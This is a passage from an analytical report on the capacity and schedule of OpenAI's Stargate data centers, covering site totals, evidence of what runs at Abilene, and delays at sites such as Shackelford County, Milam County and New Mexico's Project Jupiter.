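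The cancellation doesn't reduce the seven-site total of 9.3 GW, which never included the expansion. It does reduce the totals OpenAI published in 2025, because September's "nearly 7 gigawatts" included the 600 MW and October's "over 8 gigawatts" built on that figure. w.media's *Did Oracle and OpenAI scrap Texas data center expansion plans?* reports that the two companies will place the capacity at another Stargate campus already under construction. If so, that campus's figure should rise to include it, and adding another 600 MW would count it twice.

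OpenAI has also pulled back from two projects in Europe. In April 2026 it paused Stargate UK, which it had announced the previous September with Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), OpenAI gave no date but said it would go ahead once conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment.

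The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports that the project would start with 8,000 chips and could grow to 31,000. At Abilene's power per chip, 31,000 chips would need about 64 MW of IT power, or 91 MW of facility power. The pause was a setback for the British government, but the project's capacity is less than 1% of what the seven American sites will have.

The Decoder reported the same month that OpenAI had dropped a project in Norway. Neither country counts towards a pledge to build in the United States, so the American totals stay the same.

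### New campuses in Ohio and Georgia

OpenAI has added far more capacity than it has dropped. Most of it is at the PORTS-Pike campus in southern Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium-enrichment plant. Several figures are in circulation for this campus, and they measure different things:

- OpenAI has leased about 8 GW of IT power for 20 years. This is the figure to compare with the IT power of the other sites.
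- SB Energy and SoftBank plan to build at least 10 GW of new power generation, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing*.
- The US Department of Energy, which controls part of the land, has described a "10-gigawatt data center" with up to 10 GW of new generation, 9.2 GW of it from natural gas, Newsday reported.
- Nvidia's credit support covers an initial 4.25 GW. As Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike*, notes, Nvidia may extend it to the remaining 3.75 GW. Together these make up the same 8 GW.
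- The first 800 MW should become available in 2028.

OpenAI's 8 GW lease may well be for the Energy Department's 10 GW data center. Ten gigawatts of facility power for 8 GW of IT power would mean a PUE of 1.25, which is low for a developer's campus but plausible. Epoch AI has put the typical PUE at around 1.3. At the PUE of 1.4 used for most of the Stargate sites, the campus would need 11.2 GW. If the new power plants supply only 10 GW, the campus will need either more efficient cooling or additional power from the existing grid.

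The first phase will rely largely on the existing network of AEP, the regional utility. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its 800 MW is IT power or power drawn from the grid. If it is grid power, about 570 MW would be left for computers. Either way, the first phase is no more than a tenth of the lease, and the rest depends on new power plants and transmission lines.

Georgia's figure needs the opposite correction because it measures grid power, which has to run the cooling as well as the computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) described a data center near Savannah called Project Camellia and said the company was contracting with the utility Georgia Power for 3.2 GW, arriving in phases between 2028 and 2032. At a ratio of 1.4 between grid power and IT power, that would support about 2.3 GW of IT power. It is fair to call Project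 Camellia a 3.2 GW data center, but that figure isn't directly comparable with Ohio's 8 GW, which is IT power. Measured by IT power, Ohio is about three and a half times as large.

OpenAI has also promised to design the Project Camellia data center so that, when demand is high, it cuts its consumption before residential customers are affected. The full 3.2 GW may therefore not be available on the hottest or coldest days of the year.

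By the definitions used for the other sites, the Ohio project counts as contracted capacity because OpenAI has signed a lease. The Georgia project counts only as announced capacity. OpenAI is developing that project itself and wrote in July that it was "still at the beginning of the development process", with the design, financing and operating model all unsettled.

### Two totals

The table below lists the seven original sites separately from the two newer campuses. It omits Lordstown, which would add at most 0.2 GW of IT power or 0.3 GW of facility power to either total.

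| | IT power | Facility power | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Stargate sites | 6.7 GW | 9.3 GW | In stages to the end of 2028 |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | 8.0 GW | 11.2 GW | 2028 to 2032 |
| Project Camellia, Georgia | 2.3 GW | 3.2 GW | 2028 to 2032 |
| All nine sites | 17.0 GW | 23.7 GW | |

The larger total is imprecise because it depends on assumptions about the Ohio and Georgia sites. If the Energy Department's 10 GW is the facility power of the Ohio campus, the total for all nine sites falls from 23.7 to 22.5 GW. If Georgia's cooling is as efficient as Epoch AI assumes for the largest cloud companies, the same grid power would support almost 2.7 GW of IT power, raising the IT total to about 17.4 GW.

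Neither total includes capacity that OpenAI rents from cloud companies at undisclosed locations. TensorWave's 457 MW would raise the larger total by less than 3%. Amazon's 2 GW would add more, but without a list of sites, no one can check whether it overlaps with other announcements. The totals also exclude the chip-supply deals for the same reason.

OpenAI's own running total doesn't settle how much capacity has been announced. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Stargate Community* said the company was "well beyond halfway" to 10 GW in planned capacity, which is vaguer than the figure OpenAI had given three months earlier. OpenAI published no list of sites with its 10 GW claim in April.

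The Ohio and Georgia campuses make up 60% of the larger total's IT power. Neither is due to provide any capacity before 2028, and both have schedules that run to 2032, three years past OpenAI's 2029 target. The larger total is mainly useful as an upper estimate of what OpenAI could have at its named American campuses in 2032 if every project goes ahead at full size.

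## Establishing what is running at Abilene

Abilene is the only one of the seven sites with computers already running, and its record begins with the first land clearing at the end of May 2024. Oracle has confirmed that OpenAI has six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that all eight have been running since about 1 November 2026, which would bring the total to 824 MW, but the last 206 MW is only inferred.

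### Six kinds of evidence

Oracle's statements to investors about installed chips are the strongest evidence, because Oracle owns the chips, knows how many it has installed, and can be penalised under US securities law for misleading shareholders. Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call* reports that 42% of Abilene's capacity had been delivered by 10 June. On that call, Oracle also forecast that it would deliver another 35% within 90 days and the remainder in the following quarter, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle’s AI Infrastructure Business Drives 93% IaaS Growth*. Forecasts are weaker evidence, and Oracle opened both its June and September 2026 earnings calls by warning that results might differ from them.

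Software often produces the transcripts of these calls, so they need checking. In Oracle's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Magouyrk appears to describe 850 MW of new capacity containing "more than 3 thousand GPUs" (AI chips). Each chip would need about 280 kilowatts, which is implausible. Constellation Research reported the same sentence with 300,000 chips, which gives a plausible 2.8 kilowatts each. The Abilene figure is 618 MW in both versions.

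State building filings give expected completion dates, but these are only plans. The filing for Building 2 covered four data halls and an office, with a completion date of 24 December 2025. Epoch AI used that as the date of full operation, and a satellite image from 15 January showed Building 2 looking as finished as Building 1. But according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Crusoe's permits gave March 2026 as the completion date for Buildings 3 and 4, and they were still not online in June.

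Air permits show how much generating equipment a developer may run. Crusoe applied for a permit for a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene five months before the White House announcement, and Texas approved it six days after the announcement. At 147 MW of facility power per building, the plant could supply two buildings but not three. A permit therefore helps check whether a claimed capacity is possible, although a site with a grid connection can draw more power than its own plant supplies.

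Permit applications can also contain blueprints, and they list backup diesel generators, whose combined capacity often matches a data center's peak demand. Epoch AI warns that this match is becoming less reliable, because many of the largest AI data centers now have far less backup than they need to run at full power.

Satellite images show the equipment outside the buildings. At Abilene the most useful equipment to look for is the chillers, long rectangular machines with 24 fans each that cool the water circulating through the computer halls. It is easier to rule a building out from these images than to confirm that it is running. On 24 March 2026 Building 6 had no chillers, so it could not have been running a full load of chips. Buildings 3 and 4 had all the equipment an observer could check for from above, but they weren't fully running either.

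Thermal drone images come closer to showing that a data center is running, because working computers give off heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images and drone video to tell when a data center has started up. Its sources for Abilene include drone imagery, but none of its dated entries for the campus cites a thermal image. Even a good thermal image would leave some doubt, because a building is also warm during testing.

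Parked cars are the weakest of the six, though they have been surprisingly informative at Abilene. In September 2025, Epoch AI saw many neatly parked cars beside Building 1, and trucks and construction equipment beside Building 2. It now treats only Building 1 as fully running at that time. Six months later, fewer cars were parked beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the first two, which suggested that Buildings 3 and 4 were still starting up.

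### From chillers and chips to megawatts

When no company has disclosed a site's power, Epoch AI estimates it from the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling system has to be roughly as large as the computing load. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how cooling capacity rises with features such as the number and diameter of the fans. It then counts the units in a satellite image and calculates:

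IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is needed because the chillers have to remove heat from the power supplies and lighting as well as from the computers.

One of Google's data centers in Omaha, Nebraska, can be used to test the model. A building there has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers allow three gallons per minute for each "ton" of cooling, which is 4,396 watts for this type of tower. The permitted flow therefore corresponds to 48,160 tons, or about 212 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

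Few checks come out that well. The product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. When Epoch AI compared its estimates with other available figures, they fell between 77% and 118% of those figures. This comparison makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data. Epoch AI's general margin of error is a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, so a building estimated at 103 MW would have about an 80% chance of falling between 74 and 144 MW.

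Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model returned 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

A chip count gives a more reliable answer. At Abilene, 50,000 chips at about 2,060 watts each come to the 103 MW per building that Crusoe disclosed. Epoch AI's current total for four buildings is 412 MW, and it has also published a figure of 421 MW. These differ by only 2%, so there is little doubt about the size of the Abilene buildings.

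Fierce Network's *Crusoe starts phase 2 of 1.2 GW AI data center build* describes up to 50,000 GB200 "superchips" per building, which probably means up to 50,000 single Blackwell processors. A GB200 superchip combines two of these Nvidia processors, so the literal count would be up to 100,000. Epoch AI has found that such figures usually refer to single processors, and the power figures at Abilene support this. Two processors alone need about 2,360 watts, more than the 2,060 watts available for each unit in Crusoe's count.

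Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 applies to the size of a data center's IT load, not to whether a finished building has started operating. Outsiders know the size of Abilene well, and nearly all the error there has come from the dates.

### The record by building

The table combines Epoch AI's dates with Oracle's statements. Each figure is the running total for the campus. The 346 MW for June is 42% of 824 MW.

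| Date | Buildings | IT power | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | One running building confirmed by Oracle; exact date inferred |
| 24 December 2025 | 1–2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Capacity confirmed by Oracle in April 2026; date inferred from a state filing |
| 23 May 2026 | 1–4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Inferred, and probably about a month early |
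| 10 June 2026 | Not stated | 346 MW | about 428,000 | Confirmed by Oracle as 42% of the campus |
| 10 September 2026 | 1–6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Confirmed by Oracle |
| 1 November 2026 | 1–8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Inferred |

w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025) reported that the first two buildings were operational in September 2025, but the Oracle fact sheet published by the Office of Rep. Arrington listed only one as operational that month. Oracle began delivering racks in June, according to Crusoe (2025), and Epoch AI judged that three months was enough time to fill one building with 50,000 chips.

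Oracle's chip deliveries are a second check on the table that doesn't rely on satellite images. In December 2025, Magouyrk told investors that Oracle had delivered 96,000 chips at Abilene, according to Stocktwits' *Oracle Stock Draws Investor Attention After Buildout Of Some Data Centers*. That is 96% of what two buildings hold. At 2,060 watts each, those chips need 198 MW, close to the "200MW" that Oracle described as operational in April.

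Oracle later delivered about 69,000 chips from March to May 2026 and 131,000 from June to August, which also fits. If the first two buildings were full by the end of February, the campus had 169,000 chips at the end of May and 300,000 at the end of August. Those totals are 42% and 75% of the planned 400,000, the same percentages Oracle gave on its two calls.

The chip counts also suggest slightly different dates from Epoch AI's. The sixth building probably had its chips by 31 August, the end of Oracle's quarter, though Oracle didn't announce this until 10 September. The 412 MW that Epoch AI lists for 23 May was probably not in place until late June. If Oracle installed chips at a steady pace during the summer quarter, it would have reached 200,000 chips, enough for four buildings, around 22 June.

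Cleanview, relying on a Crusoe press release, reported that Buildings 3 and 4 were still offline in June. That doesn't quite match Oracle's 42%, which implies that more than two buildings' worth of chips had arrived. Crusoe may have counted only completed buildings while Oracle included chips in partly filled ones. Either way, fewer than four full buildings were running on 10 June.

### The mistake of April 2026

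In April, Epoch AI corrected its estimate of 600 MW of facility power. The estimate covered four buildings, but Oracle's post of 22 April implied only two. Comparing the estimate directly with Oracle's 200 MW would make it look three times too high, because Oracle's figure is for IT power, not facility power.

Several observations had been misleading. On 15 January, Building 3 seemed to have all its power and cooling equipment, and Epoch AI thought it was on track to start in about three months. On 24 March, Buildings 3 and 4 both looked complete, and Building 4 had reached the completion date in its state filing. These observations agreed with one another, but they all concerned construction. None showed how many chips Oracle had installed, and the buildings were not running because too few were in place.

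Comparing Buildings 3 and 4 with Building 1 would have revealed the mistake. Building 1 looked nearly finished on 28 June 2025, with its chillers in place, but by Epoch AI's own dates it wasn't fully running until 26 September, 90 days later. Adding 90 days to the date of the March image gives 22 June 2026, the same date as the steady-pace calculation. The exact match is partly luck, since Buildings 3 and 4 looked somewhat further along in March than Building 1 had the previous June, but the comparison would still have ruled out 1 April.

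Oracle's chip count would have been an even simpler check, but the company's latest public figure for the site was the 96,000 from December, which covered two buildings. An outsider could reasonably have assumed that some chips had arrived since then, but had no evidence of another 100,000.

In response, Epoch AI moved the start of Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. It set a new date of late May for Buildings 3 and 4, one month after Oracle's post, which also gave them the same 16 months from land clearing to operation as Building 1. That date was much closer but still too early. On 10 June the revised estimate was 412 MW and Oracle's figure was 346 MW, so Epoch AI was 19% too high, well within its factor of 1.4.

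Epoch AI had made a similar error with Building 2 in 2025. When it introduced its database that November, it said the first two buildings had both probably been fully operational on 26 September. It later changed the date for Building 2 to 24 December. Three of its estimates for Abilene have now turned out to be too early, by about three months, almost three months and one month, and none appears to have been too late. Errors in this direction are to be expected, because outsiders can see a building being finished but not the weeks of installation and testing that follow.

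### The last two buildings

As of the start of December 2026, none of Oracle, OpenAI and Crusoe appears to have confirmed that Buildings 7 and 8 are running. The latest satellite evidence is from late July, when Epoch AI found Buildings 5 to 8 roofed and structurally complete, with work continuing inside. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still includes all 824 MW in Abilene's current capacity. The ranking has a general warning that its figures are estimates, but it doesn't separate the capacity Oracle has confirmed from the rest.

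The November date comes from comparing two buildings. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 3 had taken seven months from that stage to begin operating in April, so Building 8 would be ready seven months after March. Epoch AI has since changed its date for Building 3 to 23 May, which by the same reasoning would make Building 8 ready in mid-November. If Building 3 instead began operating in late June, as Oracle's chip figures suggest, Building 8 would be ready in the second half of December.

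Estimates based on the pace of chip deliveries are more optimistic. Oracle had about 100,000 chips left to install after August. At its summer pace, installing them would take 70 days, until about 9 November. At its slower pace from March to May, it would take until January 2027.

Oracle's own forecast supports the earlier date. On the June call, Oracle said it would deliver another 35% of the campus in 90 days, which would have brought the total to 77% around 8 September. The actual figure on 10 September was 75%, very close to the forecast. Oracle planned to deliver the remainder in its following quarter, which ended on 30 November, but in September it gave no new date for the last two buildings.

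Both buildings are probably running or nearly so, but the evidence is too weak to count them as delivered. The next good chance to confirm their status is Oracle's quarterly report, which FN2's *Oracle Corporation earnings overview* lists for 14 December.

Even a November start would be later than the companies first planned. In March 2025, Crusoe expected to energize the first two buildings by mid-2025 and complete the other six by mid-2026 (Crusoe, 2025). It met the first target. Oracle still gave the mid-2026 date in its September 2025 fact sheet. But when Crusoe announced its Microsoft expansion in spring 2026, the target for the whole 1.2 GW campus was the end of 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe plans 900 MW campus in Abilene to support Microsoft workloads*.

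The building shells were finished close to the original schedule. Crusoe put the last structural beam in place on Building 8 by November 2025, and all the roofs were on by July. Most of the delay therefore came in fitting out the buildings and installing chips. Epoch AI had forecast in November 2025 that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power, which takes seven buildings, in July 2026. Oracle had delivered only six by September, so that forecast was at least two months early.

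### Winter shutdowns and model training

Power and cooling faults took Abilene offline for days at a time in its first winter. Only the first one or two buildings were running then, so the shutdowns affected at most about 206 MW. The site's listed capacity would have stayed the same throughout.

How much computing such failures remove depends on how long they last, and Cleanview, which relayed the reports, gives no figure for total downtime. For example, ten days offline in a 90-day winter would remove 11% of the computing that OpenAI could have done there. A data center that opened later but never failed could eventually catch up in total computing.

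Abilene was more likely to have early faults than a conventional data center because Crusoe was building a large power plant as well as the computer halls. The plant uses turbines derived from aircraft engines, which Crusoe could get sooner than the larger turbines that utilities normally buy. The operators also have to manage large swings in the campus's power demand to protect the chips. According to Cleanview, an OpenAI engineer told The Information that Crusoe's "fail and iterate" strategy "has definitely not been cheap".

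OpenAI reported on 29 April 2026 that it had trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work together for long periods, so this is much stronger evidence of useful operation than live power or a finished roof. The training is also compatible with the reported shutdowns, because developers regularly save a model's progress and can resume from the last saved version.

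OpenAI's statement is a limited measure of capacity. Only two buildings were operational a week earlier, so GPT-5.5 can have used at most about 100,000 chips at Abilene, or 255,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI didn't disclose how many chips the run used or for how long. The run may have occupied only part of the campus. Epoch AI points out that a data center can run many jobs in parallel, and Crusoe had reported both training and inference (running finished models for users) at Abilene in September 2025.

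Later evidence suggests that the site became more dependable. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that the time needed for customer acceptance, the check a customer makes before taking over new equipment, had fallen to 24 hours at Abilene. A shorter check could be less thorough, but OpenAI also trained the newer GPT-6 Astra there. By the time OpenAI released that model, months after the winter shutdowns, Oracle had installed about three times as many chips.

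## Measuring delay at the sites not yet running

At full size, the six Stargate sites other than Abilene should provide about 5.9 GW of IT power, almost 90% of the seven-site total. None of them is running yet, so their delivered capacity is zero, whether a site is months from opening or years behind schedule. Slippage distinguishes these sites by measuring the time between the date a company first gave for a milestone and the date it reached that milestone or now expects to reach it.

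### How to work out slippage

1. Find the earliest public date for the site and copy its exact wording. The wording shows which milestone the company meant and how firmly it committed itself.
2. Find the latest date for the same milestone. Filings with state agencies and statements from the builder are better than estimates based on satellite images, but an estimate will do if nobody has published anything else.
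3. Subtract the first date from the latest one. If the company gave a period, use its last day, so that "late 2026" becomes 31 December 2026.
4. Look for the cause in a filing, a regulator's decision or a company statement. If none of these gives one, leave the cause blank.

Using the last day of a period favours the builder, so the measured delays are minimums. Most mistakes happen in the second step. A developer's date for handing over a building and an outsider's date for full operation can be six months apart even if nothing has gone wrong.

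When OpenAI and its partners announced the five new sites in September 2025, they gave dates only for the two SoftBank sites. The other first dates in the table come from developers, a utility and later press reports. The dates marked as estimates are Epoch AI's.

| Site | First date | Latest date | Slippage | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County | First building handed over in late 2026 | 15 February 2027 (state filing) | At least six weeks | Steel frames on at least three buildings, April 2026 |
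| Milam County | 1.5 GW, together with Lordstown, by 23 March 2027 | 31 December 2028 (estimate) | 21 months | Steel frame and part of a roof on the first building, March 2026 |
| Lordstown | "Operational" by 31 December 2026 | None | Not measurable yet | Some cleared land, February 2026 |
| Doña Ana County | Online in 2028 | 2028, according to Oracle | None announced; one outside estimate is one to two years | Finished buildings without power, November 2026 |
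| Saline Township | Full grid power in December 2027 | 31 December 2028 (estimate) | Not measurable | Groundwork for the first building, March 2026 |
| Port Washington | Completed in 2028 | 2028 | None announced | Under construction, April 2026 |

Most of these observations date from March or April 2026, so the sites have probably progressed since then. The completion dates also vary in quality. Epoch AI gives 31 December 2028 for the whole of Milam County, Doña Ana County and Saline Township, which together account for 3.6 GW of IT power, more than half of the seven-site total. The three campuses have different builders and power supplies and won't all finish on the same day, so the date is closer to a placeholder than a forecast for each building. Some buildings will presumably open earlier.

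Epoch AI reached that date for each site by adding about a year to an earlier date. For Doña Ana County, the earlier date was the end of 2027, which a stormwater permit lists as the end of construction. For Saline Township, it was December 2027, when the utility DTE Energy is due to supply the campus's full load, though Epoch AI noted that this could move by a year. The margin is sensible, since Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene were too early three times. But it doesn't count as delay, because DTE and the developer may not use the extra year. The Saline Township entry therefore stays blank until someone publishes an opening date to compare with Epoch AI's estimate.

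Lordstown, by contrast, has an original target date but no current one. According to the September 2025 announcement, SoftBank had broken ground there on "an advanced data center design" that was "on track to be operational next year". That deadline is now less than four weeks away, and the community has banned future data centers. The announcement gave no size for Lordstown alone, so SoftBank could meet the wording with one small building. The site makes little difference to a count in gigawatts, because it will provide less than 0.3 GW of facility power.

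### Shackelford County's first building

Vantage gave late 2026 as the date for its first building in Shackelford County. The developer's state filing now gives 15 February 2027, and Epoch AI expects the building to be fully operational on 15 August 2027. Measured from the end of 2026, the delay is 46 days using the filing's date and seven and a half months using Epoch AI's.

The length of the delay depends on what Vantage's date meant. Epoch AI reads it as the date Vantage would hand over a finished building to Oracle. The February filing also concerns a finished building, so on that reading the delay is 46 days. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*, a profile of the campus, says Vantage and Oracle promised that the building would "come online" in the second half of 2026, which would make August 2027 the date to compare. Epoch AI's reading fits Vantage's role better, because a landlord controls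 when it hands over a building but not when Oracle fills it with chips. The longer delay still matters to OpenAI, which can't use the building until the chips are in.

The August estimate may also be too late, because it includes Epoch AI's standard six months for fitting out. At Abilene, the permit date for Buildings 3 and 4 was March 2026, and Oracle's chip deliveries suggest that both were running by late June, about three months later. The same gap in Shackelford County would have the first building running in mid-May 2027. Cleanview expected first power there between late 2026 and the second quarter of 2027, based on how long Abilene's first phase took, measured both from the start of construction and from a similar stage of building.

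Two trackers can easily appear to disagree about the later buildings. Cleanview expects most of the campus's buildings and power to come online in 2027. The state filings give 2027 completion dates for seven of the ten buildings, which supports that timing for construction. But if we allow six months for fitting out, as Epoch AI does, only three of them would be running by the end of that year, with 420 MW of IT power. The tenth would start running on 11 November 2028.

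No filing or company statement gives a reason for the first building's delay from late 2026 to February. The late permit for the gas engines probably didn't cause it. VoltaGrid already had permission for 709 MW of engines before Texas approved the full plant in November 2026. One building needs about 196 MW of facility power, so the earlier permit would have covered at least the first two.

Power could still delay the opening. The campus has no public plans for a grid connection, so a finished building will have no power until VoltaGrid has engines running beside it. In mid-April 2026, Cleanview found no generating equipment in satellite images of the site. Engines in the next set of images would be better evidence of a 2027 opening than another finished roof.

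### SoftBank's 18 months

The partners wrote on 23 September 2025 that Milam County and Lordstown "can scale to 1.5 gigawatts over the next 18 months", which means by 23 March 2027. Epoch AI expects Milam County, which accounts for 1.2 GW of that total, to be complete on 31 December 2028, just over 21 months later.

The partners gave a timeframe with the phrase "can scale to," so it is fair to treat it as a forecast, though not a commitment, and measure how far off it was.

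The 21 months of slippage include a year that Epoch AI added to its estimate, partly because projects are more likely to run late than to finish early. Without that year, the slippage is about nine months. Epoch AI found that large data centers have taken a median of 2 to 2.5 years to go from land clearing to 1 GW. Crews began clearing the Milam County site on 27 September 2025, so that pace would put completion around 1 January 2028.

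Abilene is another useful comparison because its IT power is close to the 857 MW that Epoch AI expects at Milam County. If Abilene's last two buildings were running by November 2026, the whole campus took about 29 months from the start of land clearing. At that pace, SoftBank would finish Milam County in late February 2028, 11 months after the announced period ends. A delay of about a year is therefore a better central estimate than 21 months, and Epoch AI's date is at the cautious end of the range.

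The original forecast was ambitious. It required SoftBank to build a campus the size of Abilene in 18 months, beginning four days after the announcement. At Abilene, only one of the eight buildings was running 18 months after crews began clearing land.

Milam County's first building was due by October 2026. In March, Epoch AI saw its steel frame going up and roofing under way. Based on a comparison with Abilene, Cleanview allows 12 months from that stage until a building goes live, which would mean March 2027 here. A handover could come several months earlier because the landlord only has to provide a building with power and cooling, so the October target was difficult but possible. The handover counts as unconfirmed without a statement from SB Energy or OpenAI.

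### New Mexico's missing gas pipeline

The Doña Ana County campus, known locally as Project Jupiter, is the clearest case of a site whose buildings are ahead of its power supply. Epoch AI saw no finished roofs there on 22 June 2026. In October, crews were working on the cooling equipment but had not started on the power plant, because the developers were waiting for an air permit, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026). *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reported that by early November the campus had finished buildings but no power for them.

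The developers, STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets, originally planned to generate electricity with gas turbines, which needed a new pipeline. In January 2026, Transwestern, a subsidiary of the Texas company Energy Transfer, applied to build one and asked for fast approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines. Transwestern calls the pipeline the Green Chile Project. Cleanview describes it as a 17-mile, $60 million line that would carry gas from the El Paso system to the campus.

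On 27 April, Oracle and BorderPlex replaced the turbines and their diesel backup with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy. These cells produce electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. The change addressed some of the complaints about air pollution, but the campus still needed the gas pipeline.

The pipeline is meant to supply the whole campus, not just a first phase. It would deliver 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day (a dekatherm is a million British thermal units), equivalent to a steady 4.9 GW of heat. Fuel cells that turned half of that energy into electricity would produce 2.45 GW, the campus's planned capacity.

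The pipeline's route crosses land that New Mexico holds in trust, so the state's elected land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, has a say over it. She refused permission in March 2026 and again on 15 July. D’Ammassa (2026), in *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*, reports that she refused the second time because the pipeline would bring the state little revenue and harm the environment. Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, quotes her as seeing "no significant benefits for state lands".

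FERC's staff protested in April that the federal application was incomplete, and environmental groups also filed challenges. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) relays an analysis by SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-center research firm. Under the fast procedure, Transwestern could have started building if nobody had objected within 60 days, or if it had settled the objections in time. The settlement deadline passed on 13 May, leaving a full review of 18 to 24 months.

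SemiAnalysis went through four ways around the problem in July and found that none of them worked:

- The fast federal procedure would have avoided a full review, but it had already failed in May.
- Transwestern could have escaped federal review under a legal exemption for certain pipelines within a single state. FERC asked in June whether it applied, and Transwestern conceded that it didn't.
- The pipeline could avoid state land. But the preferred detour was rejected, a landowner refused access for another, and a further route had no surveys or cost estimate.
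- Trucks could bring liquefied gas until the pipeline opened. This would support 100 to 200 MW at best, with about 55 tankers a day for every 100 MW.

Trucks could therefore supply at most 8% of the planned generation, and supplying all of it would take about 1,350 tankers a day. SemiAnalysis concluded that the campus could be one to two years late.

Transwestern is more optimistic. On 14 August it told FERC that the pipeline would enter service on 1 February 2027 instead of 15 August 2026, a delay of 170 days, as Stan reported. But if the full review began when the fast procedure failed in May, the new date leaves less than nine months for a process that SemiAnalysis expects to take at least 18. A review of 18 to 24 months would end between November 2027 and May 2028. The original plan left about three months between the end of the fast procedure and first gas. With the same interval, gas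 would arrive between February and August 2028, 18 to 24 months later than first planned.

In October, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called FERC's review of the pipeline "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*).

The power plant needs a separate air permit from the state, and that date has moved several times:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | The state moves its decision deadline from 22 April to 21 July to make time for a public hearing |
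| August 2026 | The New Mexico Supreme Court pauses a hearing due to start on 14 September |
| 17 September 2026 | The court lifts the pause |
| Early November 2026 | The state and the developers ask to delay the hearing |
| 23 November 2026 | Deadline for the state's decision, as it stood in September |

The state had received more than 7,000 public comments by March, according to *New Mexico delays decision on data center air permits* (Prokop, 2026). The court paused the hearing after New Energy Economy, a clean-energy group, argued that holding it before the pipeline was approved was premature (KANW, 2026). The judges later unanimously rejected the challenge, according to *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026).

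That left the state 67 days to hold the hearing and decide. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the timeline unrealistic and reported that neither the Environment Department nor the hearing officer would rule on it. The November request was the first time the developers themselves had asked for more time.

The date has slipped seven months, from 22 April to 23 November, and the request for a later hearing could delay it further. The state isn't responsible for all of the delay, because the April deadline was for a design with two gas-fired power plants, which the developers changed five days after that date.

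### What Oracle's force majeure notice means

On 24 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the Blue Owl subsidiary responsible for building the campus. A force majeure clause excuses a party to a contract from its obligations when events outside its control interfere. Oracle wants to be able to delay scheduled payments if the campus misses its 2028 target, according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026).

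The notice shows that Oracle considered a delay likely enough to protect itself against paying for a campus it couldn't use. It doesn't establish that the project is late, or by how much, and the other side can dispute whether the clause applies. The notice also doesn't end the lease, and Oracle isn't using it to withdraw as the main tenant.

Both companies played down the notice. Oracle told CNBC that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule", and Blue Owl told Bloomberg that the notice "does not change the financial commitments" to the project. Neither statement contradicts the notice, since Oracle can expect to meet the 2028 target and still want protection if it doesn't, and Blue Owl's remark doesn't address the schedule.

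In April, Oracle announced that construction "continues to move forward on schedule", and progress on the buildings since then supports that. In May, however, it warned FERC that "time is of the essence" for the pipeline. By late July, according to the energy-industry news site Inspenet, Oracle was saying that some of its forecasts depended on the state and federal governments approving the air permit and pipeline as planned.

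Part of the campus could still meet the 2028 target. Gas could arrive that year even after a full federal review, provided the pipeline had a route and the developers had built the power plant in the meantime. The full 1,750 MW of IT power looks unlikely to be running by the end of 2028, because work on the plant had not started by October 2026. ServerNews doesn't give the starting date for SemiAnalysis's estimate of one to two years. Counted from the end of 2028, it would mean the end of 2029 or 2030. Oracle's 2028 remains the official date in the table, and the longer estimate belongs beside it.

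### Georgia and the 2027 review

Project Camellia, the planned data center near Savannah, isn't one of the seven sites, so its delay should be counted separately. On 13 August 2026, Georgia Power postponed the start of its 25-year contract to supply OpenAI after state regulators signalled that they would object to the terms. Skibell (2026), in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*, reports that the utility had 12 days, until 26 August, to satisfy the regulators. A formal objection would have triggered a 30-day delay.

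Twelve days hardly matter for a project whose power arrives in phases between 2028 and 2032. A rejected or rewritten contract would matter much more, so the regulators' ruling is the document to check when updating the Georgia line. OpenAI's agreement with a utility doesn't secure the power if a regulator can still block the agreement.

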